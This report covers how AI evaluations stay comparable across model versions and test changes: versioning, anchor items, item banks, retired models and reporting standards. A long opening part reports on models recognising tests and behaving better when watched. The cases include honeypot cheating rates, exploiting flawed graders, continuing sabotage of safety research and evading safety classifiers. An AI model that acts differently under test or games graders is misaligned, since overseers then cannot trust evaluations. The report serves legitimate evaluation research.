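The first two results come from AISI, and Anthropic published them in the model's system card. On the first task, where guessing would give 50%, Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Opus 4.8 86%, Mythos Preview 84% and Mythos 5 88%. AISI ran all five models with the same new prompts, which raised every model's accuracy, so these figures can't be compared with AISI's earlier ones. They also aren't estimates of r, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

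Counting a model's remarks about being tested comes closer to r, but the count depends on which remarks qualify as suspicion. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) distinguish hedged remarks that something might be a test from confident recognition, and they also count comments about being in a sandbox or an artificial scenario. Moving the threshold by one step could change the reported rate a lot. The method also fails when developers hide their models' reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examined how changes to a test's scenario affected these remarks, but only for models whose reasoning was consistently available.

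A model can seem more aware of being tested just because its phrasing has changed. According to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals, and to how the model worded them, than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. Different audits can also show opposite trends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model voiced more suspicion than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own audit, but results from Petri, a separate auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic apparently trusted its own audit.

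Researchers can use a model's internal activity to detect suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in its output. The simplest method is a linear probe, a formula fitted to that activity to separate test prompts from real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes did this in all six models studied with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it.

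Anthropic now uses a more elaborate method, in which one AI model examines another's internal activity through a tool that translates it into words, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that suspicion of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the four. Transcripts in which the model suspected a test but didn't act on the suspicion score lower, so models may recognise tests more often than these figures suggest. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

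The recognition rate also depends on the test. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic measured a related habit, reasoning aloud about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. This happened in most of the long coding tasks at the start of training, and in about 5% of the tasks meant to teach good behaviour by the end. A model's recognition rate on coding tests is therefore a poor guide to its rate on safety tests. To compare Mythos 5.1 fairly with Opus 5, Anthropic gave both models tasks from the same 16 coding environments, and they mentioned graders about equally often.

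### Experiments that change recognition

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can give a misleading estimate of how recognition changes behaviour, because the two sets of runs may come from different scenarios. Suppose half the scenarios are blatant traps, which a model recognises as tests 80% of the time, and the other half are subtle, which it recognises 20% of the time. It misbehaves in 1% of the blatant scenarios and 6% of the subtle ones, whether or not it recognises them. It will then misbehave in 2% of the runs where it recognises a test and 5% of the others, even though recognition has no effect. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to change recognition while keeping the scenario fixed.

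The simplest way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice used a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's cheating rate was 23 percentage points lower than the older model's without the line and 46 points lower with it.

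Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a larger set of honeypots, in about 10% of runs compared with 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of the difference on the honeypots comes from Fable 5.2 recognising them as tests. These results are tentative. The experiment with the added line used a single environment, and the line may have reminded the model to behave well. A similar line could have the same effect in real use.

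Researchers can also weaken the internal activity associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work when researchers already know how the model behaves with real users.

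The effects have been smaller in a normally trained model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness in that model modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. It had little effect on other tests. Suppression also reduced the model's voiced suspicion that it was being tested more than its unvoiced suspicion.

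Partial suppression can have a small effect even when the gap is large. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a researcher lowers the new model's recognition rate from 80% to 60%. The observed rate of misbehaviour rises only from 2.8% to 4.6%, while the rate in real use is still 10%. The researcher can estimate the gap by dividing the change in the observed rate by the change in r, which gives 1.8 / 0.2 = 9 points. The 1.8-point rise can't be interpreted without a good measurement of how far r fell.

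### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test usually changes a model's behaviour only slightly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced significantly more suspicion of being tested than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. It also reported that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

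There is also a more benign explanation for the Opus 4.6 result. A model may think "this could be a test" as part of noticing that a request is suspicious. If a real criminal's request would arouse the same thought, the model would refuse that too. To allow for this, let s be the share of comparable real conversations in which the model wrongly suspects a test, and let m(use) now mean its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing. The error in the test is then:

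error = (r − s) × [m(use) − m(test)]

If r is 0.8 and s is 0.7, the test shows 2.8% and the true rate is 3.7%, so the error is 0.9 percentage points instead of 7.2. Mowshowitz says this hypothesis shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to measure how often models suspect a test in real conversations that involve misuse.

These replies are reasonable for the models that researchers have studied, but they don't carry over to the next model. Fable 5.1 barely reacted to being told about the test and Fable 5.2 reacted strongly, so in that environment the gap went from 4 points to 27 in one release. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Nayan and colleagues (2026) also found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently. Developers therefore need to measure the gap afresh for each model. Publishing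 only the recognition rate isn't enough, because the gap also depends on how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### Comparing automated alignment assessments

Anthropic's main evidence that one Claude model behaves better than another comes from an automated audit, described in the Opus 5 system card. An investigator model generates a conversation from one of about 1,600 scenario descriptions, playing the user and often simulating tool results. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deception and reckless use of tools. The audit uses each description twice, for about 3,200 sessions per tested model.

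Anthropic put Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 through the same audit as Opus 5, so the scores in that system card come from the same scenarios, investigators and judge. The exact conversations differ, because the investigator reacts to what the model does and can rewind and try something else.

Scores from different system cards are much harder to compare. The judge scores every session on every dimension, even when the session's subject makes the behaviour being scored unlikely, so the averages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. If a model averages 1.5 over 1,600 scenarios on a scale where 1 is best, adding 400 routine scenarios that all score 1 lowers the average to 1.4. Anthropic says the scores are valuable "primarily for comparing between models". In June it announced that it had found Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The claim that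 the level is similar to Opus 4.8's is therefore better supported than the claim that it is low.

The auditing models change too. Mythos 5 judged the July audit, and one of the investigators was a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Anthropic had released neither model when it published its audit of Mythos Preview in April, so the April scores almost certainly came from a different set-up. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. If Mythos 5.1 became the judge, it might favour Claude models over other companies' models, with less effect on comparisons between Claude models. The July audit also added new dimensions, including how often a model acts without required human approval. Older models have no scores on these dimensions unless Anthropic re-runs them.

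Re-running old models removes all these differences except recognition. The published recognition rates allow a rough limit on its effect. Suppose that the 32% for Opus 5 and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 include every run in which suspicion affected behaviour, and that suspicion always prevented misbehaviour. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, their observed misbehaviour rates would be in the ratio 0.68 to 0.57, so the newer one would appear to misbehave 16% less often. A much larger improvement would need another explanation, unless the internal method misses many cases.

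In one of AISI's tests, a model has to continue a transcript in which it has already begun to undermine AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 13.6% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 0.8% and Opus 5 in only 2 of 1,482. For Opus 5 to have the same tendency as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise the test and behave well in at least 99% of runs. It mentioned a possible test in only 2.8%, so most of the difference between the two models is probably real. To have the same tendency as Opus 4.8, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test and behave well in only about 83% of runs. That is more plausible, because it can tell real transcripts from imitations 95% of the time. AISI says it can't be confident that good results on its tests represent behaviour in real use.

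### Tests drawn from real use

One way to lower r is to make tests more like real use. AISI says new methods for making its scenarios realistic helped keep Opus 5's remarks about tests rare. Anthropic's audit includes 163 scenarios that begin with real sessions from inside the company, chosen because they offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. OpenAI goes further by having a new model rewrite the last reply in recent conversations, so the user's side is entirely real. This works best for chat, because when an agent continues an old session, the files and tools it uses have to be simulated, and the model may notice.

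Developers can avoid relying on simulations by monitoring models in actual use. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models and found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It judged this rate to be about the same as Mythos 5's, although Opus 5 looked clearly better in the audit and in AISI's sabotage test. These measures cover different behaviours, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the audit would expect a larger improvement in staff use.

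Published rates of this kind are too coarse to rank models. Rates of 0.009% and 0.0009% would both be reported as below 0.01%, even though the first is ten times higher. The rates also depend on the monitor recognising these rare cases. Real use also changes between models. Anthropic noticed that Fable 5.1 might misrepresent users' wishes to other agents slightly more often than Mythos 5, but said that changes in its safeguards and instructions could explain this.

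Real use also rarely gives a model an easy chance to do something dangerous, such as sabotage safety research, and nobody should create such chances outside a test. Evaluators therefore still need artificial scenarios for those behaviours, while monitoring real use is better suited to common ones. For behaviours that both methods can measure, evaluators could compare how much a new model improves in each. If misbehaviour falls by two thirds in artificial scenarios but stays level in matched real conversations, a likely explanation is that the new model is better at recognising tests.

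## How to keep a series of scores comparable

A test used for several years will almost certainly change, and there are five main ways to plan for this.

| Design | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the test | New models take the old version | Known faults stay in the test | Models reach full marks or learn the items |
| Back-fill | Older models take the new version | New runs for every older model | Developers have withdrawn some of the models |
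| Run both versions side by side | Some models take both | Two sets of runs during the changeover | Too few models take both |
| Keep secret anchor items | Every version includes some of the same unpublished items | Outsiders can inspect less of the test | The anchor items leak or become too easy |
| Draw from a calibrated bank | Each model takes items of known difficulty | Many models must first answer every item | New models outgrow the models that set the difficulties |

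### Version labels and a worked upgrade

Evaluators can't choose among these designs if they don't notice that a test has changed. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect framework that METR adopted, gives every test a label such as 3-A. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, the number goes up whenever a change could give the same model a different score, for example a new prompt, dataset or scoring rule. The letter changes when an update could break other people's code, for example by renaming the setting "max_toks" to "max_tokens". Results from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but results from 3-A and 4-A may not be. Each new label also needs an entry in a public changelog.

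Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* works through an upgrade of MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 its label went from 3-A to 4-B. The time limit for each task rose to six minutes, which could raise scores and so required a new number. Users could also now set the processing power and memory, which probably explains the new letter. The guide gives these illustrative scores:

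| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Someone who tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4 would report a gain of 4.6 points. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 reduces the gain to 3.5 points, and keeping both models on version 3 reduces it to 3.1. The upgrade from version 3 to version 4 therefore added 1.1 points to GPT-4o's score and 1.5 to GPT-5's. Matching the versions removes this bias, but the standard errors are still between 4 and 7 points, so none of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

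Two scores with the same version number may still not be fairly comparable. The number changes when the test's own code changes, but not when another company updates an AI grader it hosts. Users of 4-B can also choose how much memory to allow, so two results with that label may come from quite different hardware.

Freezing is cheap at first. If an evaluator has tested 20 models and wants to add one, freezing takes one set of runs and back-filling takes 20. At $10,000 per model, roughly the cost of the hacking tests discussed earlier, back-filling would cost $200,000. Evaluators often compromise by back-filling only the models that matter most to the trend, as METR did.

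### Anchor items and reference models

An evaluator who keeps secret anchor items has to replace them gradually, because any item may eventually leak. Suppose a test has 100 anchor items, and each year the evaluator retires the oldest 25 and adds 25 new ones. Consecutive editions then share 75 items, no item stays in use for more than four years, and outsiders can inspect the retired ones. However, editions four years apart share no items, so comparing them requires linking them through the editions in between, and each link adds some error.

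Rotation also helps to detect leaks. If older models score the same on this year's anchor items as on the three-year-old ones, but a new model scores much better on the three-year-old ones, the older items have probably leaked.

Testing a closed model usually means sending the test items to its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. An evaluator would struggle to check whether a company had kept this promise.

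The difficulty of anchor items also has to suit the models' ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item only if at least one model in a reference group passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Scores become imprecise for models far outside that group's range of ability, so the method generates new items near the limit of such a model's ability and places them on the same scale.

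When the grader changes, evaluators can use saved answers as the anchor that keeps scores comparable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade 2,377 school essays. In each of five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the two differed in strictness, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing the grader could therefore make a class appear to get 133 points worse. Calibrating the graders against essays that people had already marked reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

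Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Calibration corrected each grader's average strictness, but not its disagreements with people about individual essays. The method is useful for AI evaluations because it needs only a model's saved answers, so it still works when the model is no longer available.

Evaluators can also use a model as a fixed reference by running it on every version of a test. An open model is safest because anyone with a copy can keep running it. The reference should not be too strong or too weak. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied tests in which a judge compares each model's answers with a reference model's. Across 22 reference models and more than 850,000 comparisons, the best and worst models made the poorest references. OpenAI's o3, for example,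 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so those questions did little to separate the others. A reference that is average today will be weak in two years, so evaluators have to rotate reference models too.

### Drawing items from a calibrated bank

An item bank is a large collection of items whose difficulty and discrimination an evaluator has already estimated with item response theory (IRT). Two models can take different items from the bank and still get scores on one scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this idea to choose items for each model as the test went along. They estimated the item parameters for six well-known benchmarks from the public results of 102 models. After each answer, their method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item with the most information, defined as:

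information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of success. With a = 1, an item the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25 units of information. An item it has a 95% chance of getting right provides about 0.05, so it takes about five of these to provide as much information as one item at 50%.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, using 61 to 94 copies of each saved at different stages of training. They measured how far off a score on one benchmark was in predicting a model's rank on another test of the same ability, and how much scores fluctuated from one saved copy to the next. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

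| Items per benchmark | Rank error, random items | Rank error, chosen items | Fluctuation, random items | Fluctuation, chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten chosen items did almost as well as 500 random ones. The better rank predictions came mostly from using IRT ability estimates instead of percentages, and the smaller fluctuations came mostly from choosing the items rather than drawing them at random. The method also avoided faulty items, because these tend to have low discrimination. In tests of 100 items from MMLU, it picked a mislabelled item about once in every 100 tests, compared with three times in every four tests for random selection.

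The bank stops working well when new models are much better than the ones used to calibrate it. If none of the 102 models could solve a group of items, the data can't show which of those items are harder, so the method assigns them all the same difficulty. A much stronger model is soon given these items, and its score then depends on difficulties that are little more than guesses. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly. But recalibration can change old scores, as it did for Anthropic's capabilities index, so some items or models have to stay fixed to keep the scale the same.

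Leaks are a particular problem for this design because strong models tend to be given the same few hard items, so those items are the most exposed.

### When an old model is no longer available

Evaluators often can't go back and test an old model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 language-technology papers, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those 20,575 papers, 34% used at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so for many results an evaluator can't tell which model to re-run.

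*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 538 days between a biomedical paper's publication and the retirement of a model it used, among models with a known retirement date. Providers usually announce these dates in advance, so evaluators planning a new version of a test can run the old models on it while they are still available.

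If an old model is no longer available, its saved answers may still be enough to work out a range for what it would have scored on a new version of the test. Suppose the new version has 100 items, 70 kept from the old version and 30 added, and the old model got 45 of the 70 right. It would have scored between 45, if it failed all the new items, and 75, if it passed them all. A new model that scores 82 is therefore at least 7 points ahead, but one that scores 70 could be anywhere from 25 points ahead to 5 points behind.

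An extra assumption can narrow these limits. If the new items would have been at least as hard for the old model as the ones it took, it would have got at most 64% of them right and scored at most 64. The new model scored 70, so it would be ahead by at least 6 points. The evaluator can check this assumption on other models that have taken both versions.

A simpler option is to compare the two models on only the 70 shared items. This is fair if the protocol was the same, but the shared items are a narrower test, and probably an easier one if the evaluator added the new items to make the test harder.

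Sometimes the old model is still available but can't work with the new protocol, for example because it can't use the tools the new test provides. The evaluator can then run the new model under the old protocol as well and compare the two models without those tools. This shows whether the new model is better without tools, but not how much more models can now do with them. If several other models have run under both protocols and their scores changed by −2 to +3 points, the evaluator could instead allow for a similar change in the old model's score. This assumes that the old model would have responded like the others, which is doubtful if it is much weaker.

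If none of this is possible, the evaluator should declare a break in the series. A graph should then show two separate lines, and any model tested on both versions should appear on both lines. Readers can still see how fast scores rose before and after the break, but they shouldn't interpret the jump between the lines as progress.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a comparison only if the report gives enough detail about both scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers, among other things, the exact model version, the number and type of items, the grading method, the active safeguards, how developers elicited the model's abilities, and the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty. For a comparison over time,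 readers also need to know the version of the test and grader, the token budget, and whether the older models' scores come from new runs or an earlier report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard existed and were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the documentation for individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No report gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

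The reports also omitted different information. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by giving both.

Item-level data, which records how each model answered each item, is the most useful thing evaluators can publish for comparisons over time. With it, outsiders can compare models on shared items, rescore old results if an answer key was faulty, and calculate the limits described above. Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to publish this data by default, and have collected 10.7 million responses from 444 models in an archive called OpenEval.

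An average score can hide why models get items right. Jiang and colleagues examined a well-known test of simple deduction that asks which animal a character is afraid of. When they grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups corresponded closely to the answers. In one group of 240 items, the answer was always "sheep". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. A later model could score higher because it tended to name different animals, even if it was no better at deduction.

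### Leaks, cost and secrecy

The most obvious objection to publishing items and answers is that they will end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out items they know about, and that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers or delay publication. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and none of these measures would justify publishing anchor items still in use. But evaluators could number the items and publish which ones each model got right, without publishing their text. Readers could then compare models on shared items or look for items that favour one developer's models, but they could not discover that all the answers in a group are "sheep".

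A second concern is the cost of publishing the models' answers. The answers already exist, so evaluators need no new runs and only have to convert, check and upload the data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining a shared archive takes continuing effort from many people. Still, the cost is small compared with back-filling, and evaluators bear it while the models are still available.

Developers may also want to protect commercial secrets or avoid helping attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement of its findings. Reed and colleagues add that a single example question, with dangerous details removed, carries little risk of contamination. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers can show that results are reproducible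 by securely giving regulators the test data, code and elicitation methods. These arrangements protect secrets, but the public has to trust the third party's judgment. They work best if the third party can re-run the test instead of only reading a description of it.

### "No more capable" and "below the threshold"

Developers make two kinds of safety claim that depend on capability scores. A relative claim is that a new model is no more capable in some dangerous area than a model already in use. An absolute claim is that the new model's capability is below a fixed threshold, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

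Under the EU Code, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and there is no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. Such a model doesn't need an independent external evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report.

A test that is too easy can hide a real difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, in a format where the model picks one answer. SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The two sets of questions differed slightly, but the most likely explanation is that the easier format could no longer distinguish the models.

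Chance can also hide a difference, so a developer who finds no significant difference on a small test has not shown that the models are equally capable. If an old and a new model each score 50% on separate runs of a 200-question test, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points, so the new model could easily be 8 points better. Even with equal scores, an evaluator would need about 1,500 questions to be 95% confident that the new model is not more than 3 points better, or fewer if they compare the models question by question.

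An absolute claim requires an accurate score and a meaningful threshold, but not an older model for comparison. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 55 with a weak scaffold but would score 65 with a good one. The claim that it falls below the threshold is then false. A relative claim could still be correct if the weak scaffold also lowered the reference model's score by 10 points, though newer models often gain more from better elicitation.

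Scores for other models don't provide an absolute standard. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. This comparison was imperfect, because the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test while Gemini had taken the easier one.

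An evaluator who changes a test also has to convert its threshold to the new scale or set it again, for instance by giving the new version to human experts. If the evaluator replaces some items with harder ones but leaves the threshold at 60, a model that would have exceeded it with a 65 on the old version might score 57 on the new one and pass.

A developer who compares each model only with the one before it can miss a slow rise in dangerous capability or a slow decline in safety scores. The EU Code reduces this risk by requiring that the reference model either went through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. A model that skipped parts of the assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one, so the developer has to keep comparing new models with an older one. The developer can probably still run that older model internally, even if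 outside evaluators no longer can.
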